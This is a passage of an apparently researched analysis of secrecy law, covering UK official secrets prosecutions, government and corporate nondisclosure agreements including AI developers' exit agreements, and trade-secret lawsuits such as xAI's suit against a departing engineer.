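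This did not free everyone else to speak. In Hansard (1974), a defence minister told Parliament that the Act and any other undertakings still applied. The 1978 concession let veterans say they had worked on Ultra and describe how commanders used it, but they still could not explain how the codebreakers had obtained the intelligence.

Gordon Welchman had run Hut 6, the section that broke the German army's and air force's Enigma messages, and later moved to the United States to work on military communications. In 1982 he published *The Hut Six Story* there, explaining how the section did its work. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation (2012) lists a secret file that the prime minister's office kept on US and British reactions to the book. Neither government prosecuted Welchman, but he lost his US security clearance and with it his consulting work.

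In 1985 the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that succeeded Bletchley, wrote to Welchman, who died that October, accusing him of damaging national security. *Sir Peter Marychurch obituary* (Norton-Taylor, 2017) recalls that Stuart Milner-Barry, Welchman's successor at Hut 6, replied by publicly blaming GCHQ's "paranoia about the preservation of ancient secrets".

### How section 2 lost its force

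Section 2 was so broad that prosecutors had to ignore most breaches, and their choices about whom to charge could look unfair. According to the bookseller Wildy's summary, David Hooper's history of the prosecutions describes cabinet ministers who escaped charges, including one who leaked Budget details twice. Sarah Tisdall, a Foreign Office clerk, was sentenced to six months in prison in 1984 for leaking documents about the arrival of American nuclear missiles to the *Guardian*.

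Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, stood trial the following year. He had sent an MP documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in the 1982 Falklands War because he believed ministers were misleading Parliament. Ponting admitted sending them and argued that he had a duty, in the interest of the state, to inform an MP. The judge told the jury that the interest of the state meant the policy of the government of the day. This left Ponting with almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him.

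Juries give no reasons, so nobody can be sure whether the jurors accepted his argument or disliked the law. In either case, prosecutors could no longer assume that proof of a leak would bring a conviction. The government also tried and failed to stop publication of *Spycatcher*, the memoir of former MI5 officer Peter Wright, through the Australian courts.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 replaced section 2 with narrower offences. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019), it protects certain classes of information, including security and intelligence, defence, international relations, and crime and special investigation powers. For several of these classes, prosecutors must also prove damage. Other official information falls outside the Act, though an official who leaks it can still lose their job.

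| Who discloses | Information | Must prosecutors prove damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence staff, and others whom a minister has formally notified | Security and intelligence | No |
| Other officials and government contractors | Security and intelligence, defence, international relations | Yes, actual or likely |
| Any official or contractor | Information that helps people commit crimes or escape custody, or that comes from authorised interception | No separate test |
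| Recipients of a leak, such as journalists | The classes above | Usually, and also that they knew or had reason to know of it |

The maximum sentence stayed at two years. The duty on intelligence staff lasts for life, and they can commit the offence even by repeating something newspapers have already printed. Supporters of this absolute rule argue that an insider's word can confirm a rumour, and that sources will not trust a service whose officers talk. The rule also spares prosecutors from explaining the damage in open court.

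Most prosecutions need the consent of the attorney general, a member of the government. In Hansard (1997), the attorney general described how he considered the public interest and consulted colleagues about disclosures in a book on the last governor of Hong Kong. This check can stop trivial cases, but it also gives a minister a say in whether to prosecute people who have embarrassed ministers.

### Shayler and Gun

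David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997 and alleged misconduct by the intelligence services. He argued that the Act had to allow for the public interest because the Human Rights Act 1998 protects freedom of expression. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that the ban on disclosure was not total because an officer could take a concern to a staff counsellor, the police or certain senior officials, and could also ask for permission to publish and challenge a refusal in court.

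The weakness in this reasoning is that an officer who thinks the service has broken the law must first ask the same service for permission to speak. Courts can review a refusal, but few serving officers would want to bring such a case. Shayler was convicted later in 2002 and received six months in prison.

Katharine Gun avoided conviction, but her case did not change the law. Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked an American request for help spying on United Nations delegations before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. She admitted the leak, and as a member of an intelligence service she could not argue that it had done no damage. Her lawyers planned to argue necessity, meaning that she had acted to prevent deaths in an unlawful war, and asked to see the government's legal advice on the invasion.

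In February 2004 prosecutors offered no evidence and the case ended, even though Gun had confessed. The attorney general told Parliament that prosecutors could not disprove the defence of necessity. Many observers suspected that the government wanted to keep its legal advice secret. The outcome closely resembles the US practice of dropping cases that would expose too much.

### The Law Commission's proposals

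Prosecutions under the 1989 Act have been rare, at about one a year or fewer. The best-known sentences are short compared with the one to five years usual for American press leakers. In 2007 David Keogh, a civil servant, received six months for leaking a record of talks between Tony Blair and George W. Bush. In 2010 Daniel Houghton, a former officer of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, received 12 months after trying to sell secret files to Dutch agents. There seems to be no British equivalent of the American referral counts, so the share of leaks that leads to a charge is unknown.

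In 2015, the Cabinet Office asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine these offences. Its 2017 consultation paper, *Protection of Official Data*, provisionally proposed heavier sentences and no public-interest defence. Open Rights Group's *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* noted that one comparison in the paper pointed to a maximum sentence of 14 years. The Campaign for Freedom of Information and ARTICLE 19 objected that the changes would punish people for disclosures unlikely to cause harm, including leaks of information that the public had a legal right to obtain.

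The commission changed its mind about the defence in its final report, in September 2020, and recommended that anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including a journalist, should be able to argue that the disclosure was in the public interest. The Independent reported that the defendant would have to justify both the subject of the disclosure and the way it was made. Someone who exposed a crime by publishing thousands of unrelated files might therefore fail. This partly answers the objection that a public-interest defence would let every official decide what to release.

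The commission also wanted an independent commissioner to investigate concerns, which would give people like Shayler somewhere to go outside their own service. Other recommendations would have helped prosecutors. Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure* reported that prosecutors would no longer have to prove damage when charging a public servant, but would have to prove a sufficiently guilty state of mind. PoliticsHome's *Reforms to UK's antiquated spying laws published by Law Commission* reported that the commission asked Parliament to consider higher maximum sentences for the most serious leaks, without naming a figure.

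In a 2021 consultation, the Home Office replied that it was not persuaded by the public-interest defence, which it thought could undermine efforts to prevent damaging disclosures. It was more sympathetic to heavier penalties, arguing that a serious leak can do as much harm as spying because many hostile states can read what one person puts online. Ministers eventually changed the law on spying but not the 1989 Act, so the maximum sentence for leaking remained two years and leakers gained no new defence.

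### Foreign powers and trade secrets

The National Security Act 2023 came into force that December and repealed the 1911 Act. Section 1 makes it a crime to obtain or disclose protected information, broadly information restricted to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Prosecutors must show a link to a foreign power and that the defendant knew, or should have known, that their purpose was prejudicial to those interests. vLex's *National Security Act 2023* (2023) gives the maximum sentence as life imprisonment.

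A defendant is linked to a foreign power if they act for a foreign state or intend to benefit one, and the link can be indirect, through a company. A leak to a newspaper without such a link still falls under the 1989 Act.

Section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 created an offence that was not in the Official Secrets Acts. It applies to anyone who obtains, copies, keeps or discloses a trade secret without authority, if the foreign-power condition is met and the person knows or should know that the conduct is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the secret related to defence or that its loss harmed national security. The Act defines a trade secret in much the usual way, but it also covers information that the owner did not guard, if an owner could reasonably be expected to guard it.

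An engineer at a British company who sold its designs to a foreign government could therefore face 14 years in prison, even if she had never worked for the state or signed anything about official secrets. If she took the same designs to an ordinary British competitor, section 2 would not apply.

### The collapse of the Cash and Berry case

The first big test of Britain's spying laws after the 2023 Act was a case brought under the old law. Police arrested Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher who had worked in China, in March 2023. Prosecutors charged them in April 2024 with gathering and providing information for China. New Statesman (2025) reports that both men have always maintained their innocence. The alleged conduct predated the new Act, so prosecutors had to show that the information might be useful to an "enemy".

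In May 2024, in a case against Orlin Roussev, who ran a spy ring for Russia, the Court of Appeal ruled that the word "enemy" could include a country that posed a current threat to national security. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), Stephen Parkinson, the director of public prosecutions, said that his staff then needed a witness to confirm that China had been an active threat at the time of the alleged offences. They first asked for this confirmation in June 2024. After 14 months, the deputy national security adviser made clear that he would not give it, because his evidence had to follow the government's policy at the time. Prosecutors dropped the China case in September 2025.

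Parkinson believed that without this evidence a judge would have stopped the trial before the jury could decide. Emily Thornberry, a member of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, replied that the court had not given a complete definition and had left the question to jurors' common sense. The witness had already written that Chinese intelligence services conducted large-scale spying against Britain. The committee's report, *Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts*, records its surprise that prosecutors thought the evidence too weak, though the committee found no deliberate attempt to obstruct them.

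The attorney general said he had "no doubt" that the case would have gone to trial under the 2023 Act, which does not mention enemies. That seems likely, but the committee was right to warn that similar problems could return. A prosecutor may still need an official to say that someone works for a foreign intelligence service, and the government may not want to say so if the service belongs to a major trading partner.

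In February 2026 the government promised guidance for officials who give evidence in national security cases. The Crown Prosecution Service accepted that prosecutors, police and government witnesses need to meet early, but did not accept a fixed deadline of 30 days after charge.

Prosecutors have since brought cases under the new Act. In September 2026 they charged Joshua Cammidge with assisting a foreign intelligence service, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Man charged with National Security Act offences* (2026). In October they charged Teddy Young, a 24-year-old member of the Royal Navy, with obtaining protected information to benefit a foreign power, which Hutchinson (2026) identifies as Russia in *Clapham man appears in court over Russian spying allegations*, and with preparing to disclose that information. The preparation charge matters for deterrence because prosecutors can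 bring it before a secret has reached anyone.

The Act also lets officials put pressure on people they have not accused of a crime. IBTimes UK's *MI5 Issues Rare Public Alert to Stop Chinese Intelligence Benefiting From UK* (2026) reports that in September 2026 MI5 warned universities that research funded through CGTRI, a Chinese body, could help Chinese spies, and told them to review their collaborations under the Act. The research included AI and cyber security, according to Koopman's *MI5 warns UK academics have been aiding Chinese spies* (2026). A university may well abandon a project after such a warning, even if no prosecutor could have proved an offence.

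## Nondisclosure agreements in government and in companies

A nondisclosure agreement, unlike Britain's Official Secrets Acts, binds only the people who sign it. In return, they get a job, access to secrets, or money when they leave.

### How a confidentiality contract works

An NDA defines what information is confidential and limits how the signer may use it and whom they may tell. A company's definition often covers almost everything an employee learns about its products, customers, staff and plans, except what is already public or the employee knew before joining. Agreements between two companies often expire after a few years, while an employee's duty may have no end date, especially for trade secrets.

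To win a lawsuit, the company has to show that, more likely than not, the employee made a valid agreement and broke it. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the employee's motive rarely matters. An engineer who posts a chart because she wrongly thinks it is public may be in breach, although a prosecutor could not show that she acted willfully. The company still has to find out who disclosed the information, which is no easier under a contract than under a criminal statute.

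| Remedy | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | A court orders her not to disclose, and can fine or jail her if she disobeys | Little use once the information is public |
| Damages | She pays for the loss she caused | The company must prove the size of the loss |
| Agreed sum | She pays an amount that the contract fixed in advance for each breach | Courts reject sums that look like punishment rather than an estimate of loss |
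| Surrender of profits | She hands over what she earned from the disclosure | No effect on someone who earned nothing |
| Forfeiture | The company cancels money or shares she would otherwise have | Works only while the company controls something she wants |

Damages deter less than their size suggests. If a disclosure costs the company $50 million and the engineer owns $400,000, a judgment for the full loss deters her little more than one for $400,000, because she can't pay the rest. Forfeiture avoids this problem because the company does not have to prove a loss or collect a debt, and if she objects, she has to sue.

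### Snepp and the author's earnings

The US government uses the strongest nondisclosure agreements. People with security clearances sign Standard Form 312, in which they promise to protect classified information indefinitely. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to prepublication review, which requires them to submit their writings to the government before publishing them.

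When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he signed an agreement not to disclose classified information and not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the CIA's work in South Vietnam, after misleading officials into thinking he would submit it for review. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

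In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that Snepp had to give up the earnings from his book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances. The Court imposed a constructive trust, which means that the law treated Snepp as holding the money on the government's behalf. The lower courts' order that he submit his future writings for review stayed in force.

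The majority chose this remedy because it thought the others would not deter anyone. Nobody could calculate the harm from such a book, and token damages would be "a hollow alternative, certain to deter no one". Punitive damages would have required a trial, possibly before a jury, in which the government might have had to reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. The same difficulty leads prosecutors to drop leak cases. The government could obtain a constructive trust by showing only that Snepp had published without permission.

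The majority reasoned that review was needed because a former officer cannot judge alone which facts would expose a source. The CIA's director had testified that Snepp's book and others like it had led sources to stop working with the agency and foreign services to complain. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the contract existed to protect classified information, which Snepp had not disclosed. He also objected that no statute, contract or earlier case authorised the Court to take Snepp's profits, and that the Court had decided a new question without a full hearing.

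Stevens was more persuasive about harm in this case. The majority answered that the government has to check manuscripts to find out whether they are harmless, so the duty to submit them must cover harmless ones too. That justifies requiring review, but it less clearly justifies taking all the earnings from a book that would have passed.

The trust deters disclosure by removing the benefit rather than adding a penalty. If the government is certain to recover every dollar, nobody will write an unreviewed memoir for money, but an author who wants to expose something loses much less. A CIA officer who wrote as "Ishmael Jones" published a book in 2008 after the agency refused to approve most of it, and said that his profits went to the children of soldiers killed in action. In *United States of America v. Ishmael Jones* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia imposed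 a trust and a permanent injunction, but by then the book had been on sale for years.

The government has found it hard to stop publication. In June 2020 a judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, because the publisher had already shipped some 200,000 copies, though the judge thought Bolton had probably broken his nondisclosure agreements. The Justice Department also sued for his earnings from the book, but dropped the case a year later under a new administration.

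### The judgment over Snowden's memoir

Edward Snowden published *Permanent Record* in September 2019 without submitting it to the CIA or the NSA for review. The government sued at once for his earnings but did not try to stop the book. According to the American Booksellers Association, Snowden argued that the government had broken the agreements first by indicating that it would not review his work in good faith. The judge rejected this defence and called the agreements unambiguous.

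In September 2020 the court entered a judgment for more than $5.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Obtains Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction Against Edward Snowden* (2020). The trust covers the book and 56 speeches, and any later income from them. Snowden replied that the judgment was "not enforceable while I am in exile", Coffee or Die reported. That was true of money he had already received in Russia, but the government had also named his US publisher in the lawsuit to stop royalties from reaching him.

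The lawsuit against Snowden required neither evidence of damage from his 2013 disclosures nor his presence in court, so it reached judgment in about a year. The criminal charges, filed in 2013, have still not come to trial. In his case the contract provided a fast and fairly certain sanction, but it was too small to affect someone who had already accepted exile.

### Edgar v. Haines and the cost of waiting for permission

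Prepublication review also applies to people who don't want to reveal secrets. The Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* describes the system as covering millions of people. In 2019 five former employees of intelligence agencies and the Defense Department challenged it. The institute, which helped represent them, argued that vague rules left authors unsure what to submit and let reviewers treat critics of the agencies more harshly.

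According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Edgar v. Coats* (the case's original name), the trial judge agreed that the rules had deterred the five plaintiffs from lawful speech, which gave them the right to sue. He dismissed the case anyway because he considered the rules a reasonable way to protect sensitive information and clear enough about what authors must submit.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in June 2021. According to the Free Speech Center, it relied on *Snepp* for the principle that the government has a compelling interest in protecting national security. The court was also reluctant to strike down a whole system when the authors were not challenging an agency's treatment of a specific manuscript. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022. An author can still contest a particular decision, but only after writing the manuscript and waiting for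 the agency's answer, and that delay alone may make commentary on current events worthless.

### A proposed agreement for all federal employees

Most federal employees have no access to classified information and have never signed this kind of contract. In *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (May 2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed a standard NDA that any agency could require new and existing staff to sign. It would cover all non-public information about matters such as internal operations, personnel and procurement, as well as discussions that precede a decision.

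OPM says the form would create no new restrictions, because ethics rules and privacy law already forbid employees to disclose such information, and that it would preserve the right to report wrongdoing. Its reasons for wanting the form include leaks about a US raid on Venezuela, the leak of personal details of about 4,500 Immigration and Customs Enforcement employees, and a story about other agencies criticising one of OPM's own plans. The draft agreement covers all three, although the first two could put lives at risk and the third mainly embarrassed OPM.

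If the duties already exist, the form would mainly affect what employees believe and what the government can do to those who refuse to sign. The form would go into each employee's permanent file, and a related proposal would make refusal to certify compliance count against a person's suitability for federal work. OPM asked the public what agencies should do about employees who won't sign. It received more than 30,000 comments, and critics said the plan would discourage people from reporting wrongdoing (Wagner, 2026, *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan*). In November, two members of Congress introduced a bill to deny the plan funding (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

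Congress has barred agencies from spending money to enforce any NDA unless it contains set wording that preserves the right to report to Congress and to inspectors general (quoted in NSA Office of the Inspector General, 2026). Wagner (2026) reported in *Watchdog* in August that the NSA's own agreements did not meet this requirement. An employee who relies only on such an agreement could conclude that she may not report wrongdoing to anyone.

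### What companies ask people to sign

Technology companies normally have new employees sign an NDA on or before their first day, in exchange for the job. Employees who sign a severance agreement when they leave receive extra pay and give up the right to sue. The agreement usually repeats the duty of confidentiality and may add a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a clause can forbid a statement even if it is true, reveals no secret and has already appeared in a newspaper.

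Meta used a severance agreement to keep Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir. She signed the agreement in 2017 and published *Careless People*, which was highly critical of the company, in March 2025. Meta went to a private arbitrator, who ordered her within days to stop promoting the book. A British MP later told Parliament that she faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The potential penalties were large enough to ruin her. The publisher had not signed the agreement and kept selling the book, which became a bestseller.

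A company can also dismiss an employee without asking a judge or an arbitrator. Most US workers are employed "at will", meaning their employer can fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. A company can therefore fire an employee it suspects of leaking on evidence too weak to convince a jury.

Companies seem to use this power much more often than the government prosecutes. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to fire more. Apple told its staff in 2018 that it had caught 29 leakers in the previous year, including contractors and suppliers' workers, and that 12 had been arrested. The 29 people Apple caught are more than twice the 13 in the counts of US government leak prosecutions for 2009–2015 and 2017–2020. Nobody outside the companies knows how many leakers they missed, and a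 company that tells its staff about the leakers it caught is trying to deter them from leaking.

At AI developers, it can be hard to tell a leak from ordinary professional contact. OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later said his supposed leak was a document on safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said the company had cited his memo to its board about weak security as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

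Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, said in February 2025 that he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post gave his personal ranking of AI models and placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 behind some of its rivals. Musk had already spoken publicly about the model.

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. But if colleagues believe she was fired for objecting, the dismissal may silence them whatever the real reason was.

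### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024 OpenAI used forfeiture on a scale that surprised employment lawyers. It paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits and vested over several years. The units had no public market, so employees could cash them in only when OpenAI arranged a sale.

OpenAI's departure papers told employees that they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The agreement they then received also contained confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, which Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed in May 2024. These terms banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

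Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle powerful AI responsibly, left the company in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. His equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and he said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Even if he had put the chance of the company canceling it at only 50%, his expected loss would have been close to $1 million.

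To carry out this threat, OpenAI only had to see who had not signed when the 60 days ran out, whereas a prosecutor has to find an anonymous source. It could then cancel the units itself, and the former employee would have needed to go to court to get them back. Because the agreement was secret, people deciding whether to sign could not easily learn what others had done.

OpenAI dropped the threat soon after it became public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Four days later, Vox published internal documents that cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Business Insider reported that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that held OpenAI's equity, and that the papers gave that company almost unlimited power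 to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading closely. Other senior executives had also signed documents containing the restrictions, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard departure papers. They still had to keep the company's secrets. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and in June he joined other current and former AI employees in calling publicly for a right to warn about risks.

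No court ruled on the agreement. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Contract law normally requires each side to give something, and a company that offers people only what they already own has arguably given nothing. OpenAI could have answered that the units had carried this condition from the start. An employee with 60 days to decide and most of her savings at stake would have had little reason to challenge the agreement in court.

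OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity, so a count of its sanctions would be zero. Nobody has published how many people signed or what they would otherwise have said, so the agreements' effect on disclosure is unknown. Still, the threat of losing equity was credible enough that most people probably thought refusing to sign was risky.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with employees. They alleged that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said that the agreements required employees to give up the rewards the law offers to people who report violations. SEC rules forbid companies to impede reports to the agency. The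 whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI employment and severance agreement and to fine the company for each unlawful agreement.

OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such reports and that it had already changed its departure process. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman about the agreements, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

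### AI developers' agreements since 2024

AI developers do not generally publish their staff contracts, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks and company statements. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and that some had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed them. It said it was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

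Anthropic later put a version of this into its safety policy. In the text in force in 2025, it promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company or from disclosing that the clause existed. This is more specific than OpenAI's statement that it had removed the clause from its standard papers, but both are promises about how a company will use its contracts. Anthropic's wording gives less help to a former employee who wants to criticise a product for reasons unrelated to safety, and neither company has given up its claim to confidentiality.

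Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection for AI employees, argue that equity still gives developers unusual leverage. Even if a company never cancels vested shares, it may decide who can take part in the next sale. An engineer might own $2 million of stock on paper and be unable to use it to buy a house. Sayidali and colleagues offer evidence that developers have this power, but do not show that any has used it to exclude critics from a sale since 2024. It would still be rational for an employee to consider the possibility.

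### Evidence that unenforceable terms still work

Researchers can't count the disclosures that NDAs prevent, but they can study what people say after the law limits the agreements. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. They compared anonymous employer reviews on the website Glassdoor from before and after the laws took effect, using reviews in other states as a benchmark.

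After the changes, ratings in the three states fell relative to those elsewhere, and workers posted more negative information. They also became less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job. This suggests that NDAs had kept some workers quiet even on an anonymous site, where the risk of detection was low. The states passed these laws in the wake of the #MeToo movement, which may have made workers there more willing to speak, although the comparison with other states accounts for any nationwide change. Complaining anonymously about a bad manager is also less risky than reporting a dangerous product under one's own name, so the result may not apply to such reports.

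J.J. Prescott and Evan Starr examined why a contract term that no court would enforce can affect behaviour. They used a survey of 11,505 US workers about noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor. Some states refuse to enforce these agreements. About 70% of workers with unenforceable noncompetes wrongly believed a court would uphold them. Workers with this belief thought their employer was more likely to sue, and they seemed more likely to pass up better jobs.

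The researchers then told some of the workers about the law in their state. This changed their beliefs and made them more willing to consider moving, but many still said that the noncompete would influence their decision. Some may have felt bound by their promise, and others may have feared a lawsuit even if they expected to win. Courts do enforce NDAs in many situations, so an employee has more reason to be cautious with an NDA than with a noncompete. She may also find it harder to tell which parts of the agreement are void.

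The most recent official review is *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO staff interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that advise employees or businesses on reporting wrongdoing. Most of the specialists said that broad or unclear NDAs discourage reports. They explained that courts would probably refuse to enforce the broadest terms, but that employees may not know this and may have to pay a lawyer to find out.

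Some people told officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, that an NDA prevented them from talking, and then refused to cooperate or limited what they said. Others helped only after notifying the company under investigation, because their agreements required it. The company could then prepare its answers and shape its employees' testimony.

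GAO did not estimate how many people had stayed silent. It chose the four agencies and six organisations by judgment rather than at random, so their experience may not be typical. The FTC's account is stronger evidence because its officials described people who withheld information and cited an NDA as the reason. But those officials could know only about people they had managed to contact.

### Where contract law stops

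Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, and a promise to hide wrongdoing from the authorities is a standard example. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down settlement terms that barred employees of the drug company Astra from talking to the agency that investigates workplace discrimination. The FTC likewise said in a 2023 memo that contract terms that impede its investigations are unenforceable. Someone who goes to a newspaper has a weaker legal position. A court may then weigh the public's interest in the information against the employer's interest in secrecy, and the result is hard to predict.

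Some states have written firmer rules. Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, a non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement cannot stop a former employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, and the agreement must include a notice of this. The notice addresses part of the problem Prescott and Starr identified. But the act protects her only if she has reason to believe the conduct was unlawful. If an AI company releases a model that its engineers think is dangerous, and no law forbids the release, the act may not protect them.

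US labour law gives most employees below the level of supervisor a right to discuss pay and working conditions with one another and to seek outside support, whatever their NDA says. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer may not even offer these workers a severance agreement whose broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms would make them give up these rights. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly. Managers do not have this protection, and a warning that an AI model could harm the public may have too little to do with working conditions to qualify.

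A contract also deters much less when the company has nothing left to withhold. A former engineer who has sold her shares and spent her severance pay no longer fears forfeiture and cannot be fired. The company could still sue her, but it would have to prove its losses and might have to hand over internal documents. The lawsuit would also draw attention to whatever she had disclosed. Current employees with unsold equity have much more to lose, and they are also the most likely to know about a problem while the company can still fix it.

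## Trade-secret lawsuits against departing employees and rivals

A company that suspects a departing engineer of taking its secrets can sue her for breaking her NDA, but it will usually add a claim under trade-secret law. Trade-secret law also lets it sue the rival that hired her, which didn't sign the NDA and can afford larger damages than she can.

Nearly every US state has adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines trade secrets similarly and lets owners sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Companies file roughly a thousand trade-secret cases in federal courts each year. In a 2010 study of earlier federal cases, the lawyer David Almeling and colleagues found that owners had sued their own employees or business partners in more than 85%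 of them.

### What the owner must prove

Suppose an AI developer has a training recipe, a document that lists the proportions of code, web text and other data in the training set, the order in which the model trains on them, and the settings that keep training stable.

| Element | Meaning | The training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Almost any technical or business information, including a record of what failed | The proportions, the settings and the notes on failed runs can all count |
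| Not generally known | Others in the field don't know it and can't readily work it out by proper means | A setting from a published paper does not count, though an unusual combination of published settings might |
| Value from secrecy | Competitors could profit from learning it | A rival could save months of work and a great deal of computing |
| Reasonable protection | The owner took sensible precautions, which need not be perfect | Access limits and NDAs help, while a folder open to every contractor hurts |

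The company must also prove misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired the recipe by improper means such as theft or bribery, or disclosed or used it in breach of a duty. A rival that receives the recipe is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipe had been misappropriated. As in a lawsuit over an NDA, the company only has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

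An engineer who changes jobs may keep using her general skills, including anything she learned at work that is common knowledge in her field. She can diagnose unstable training runs for her new employer, but she can't recreate the exact proportions of her old employer's training data. In most states, this is true even if she memorised the proportions instead of copying them. The boundary is especially hard to draw in AI research, because much of an expert's value lies in knowing which ideas are worth trying. If she steers her new team away from an experiment that failed at her old company, she may not know whether she is exercising judgement or using a trade secret.

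### From a laptop to a restraining order

A typical suit begins with the departing employee's work laptop. The company copies its contents and looks for large downloads, uploads to personal accounts and attempts to delete logs. If it finds any, it usually sends a letter demanding the files back. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the company sues and asks for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within days if he or she finds that the company is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair.

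xAI went to court in this way in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleged that Li sold about $7 million of company shares and quit three days later to join OpenAI. xAI also said he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he took secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Li has denied wrongdoing. xAI could no longer threaten the shares he had sold, but it could still threaten his next job.

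Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed a restraining order five days after xAI sued. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices, accounts and passwords for a forensic examination. He also had to return xAI's papers and list every place where he had stored its information. Until xAI confirmed that all of its confidential information was gone, he could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff.

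The order also required Li to answer written questions within a week and to testify within ten days. His lawyer conceded that there would be an order but feared that some of its terms could incriminate Li in a possible criminal case, so Lin let him specify what he would refuse to do and asked both sides for arguments. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, before any court had decided whether Li had misappropriated anything. For a well-paid engineer, losing a job offer this way may be a stronger deterrent than damages several years later.

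### Discovery, settlement and remedies

If a case continues, the judge can replace the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. During discovery, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. This may be the company's first chance to learn what a rival did with its files. It also puts the company's secrets at risk, so judges often let only outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive documents.

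A company that sues has to say exactly what it thinks someone took. California's state courts require this before discovery about the secrets can begin. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that the DTSA has no such rule, but judges can set their own limits. According to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026), Judge Lin planned to set a date in a related xAI case after which the company could not add secrets, an idea she borrowed from patent suits. Without such a deadline, a company could wait to see a rival's work and then describe its own secrets to match.

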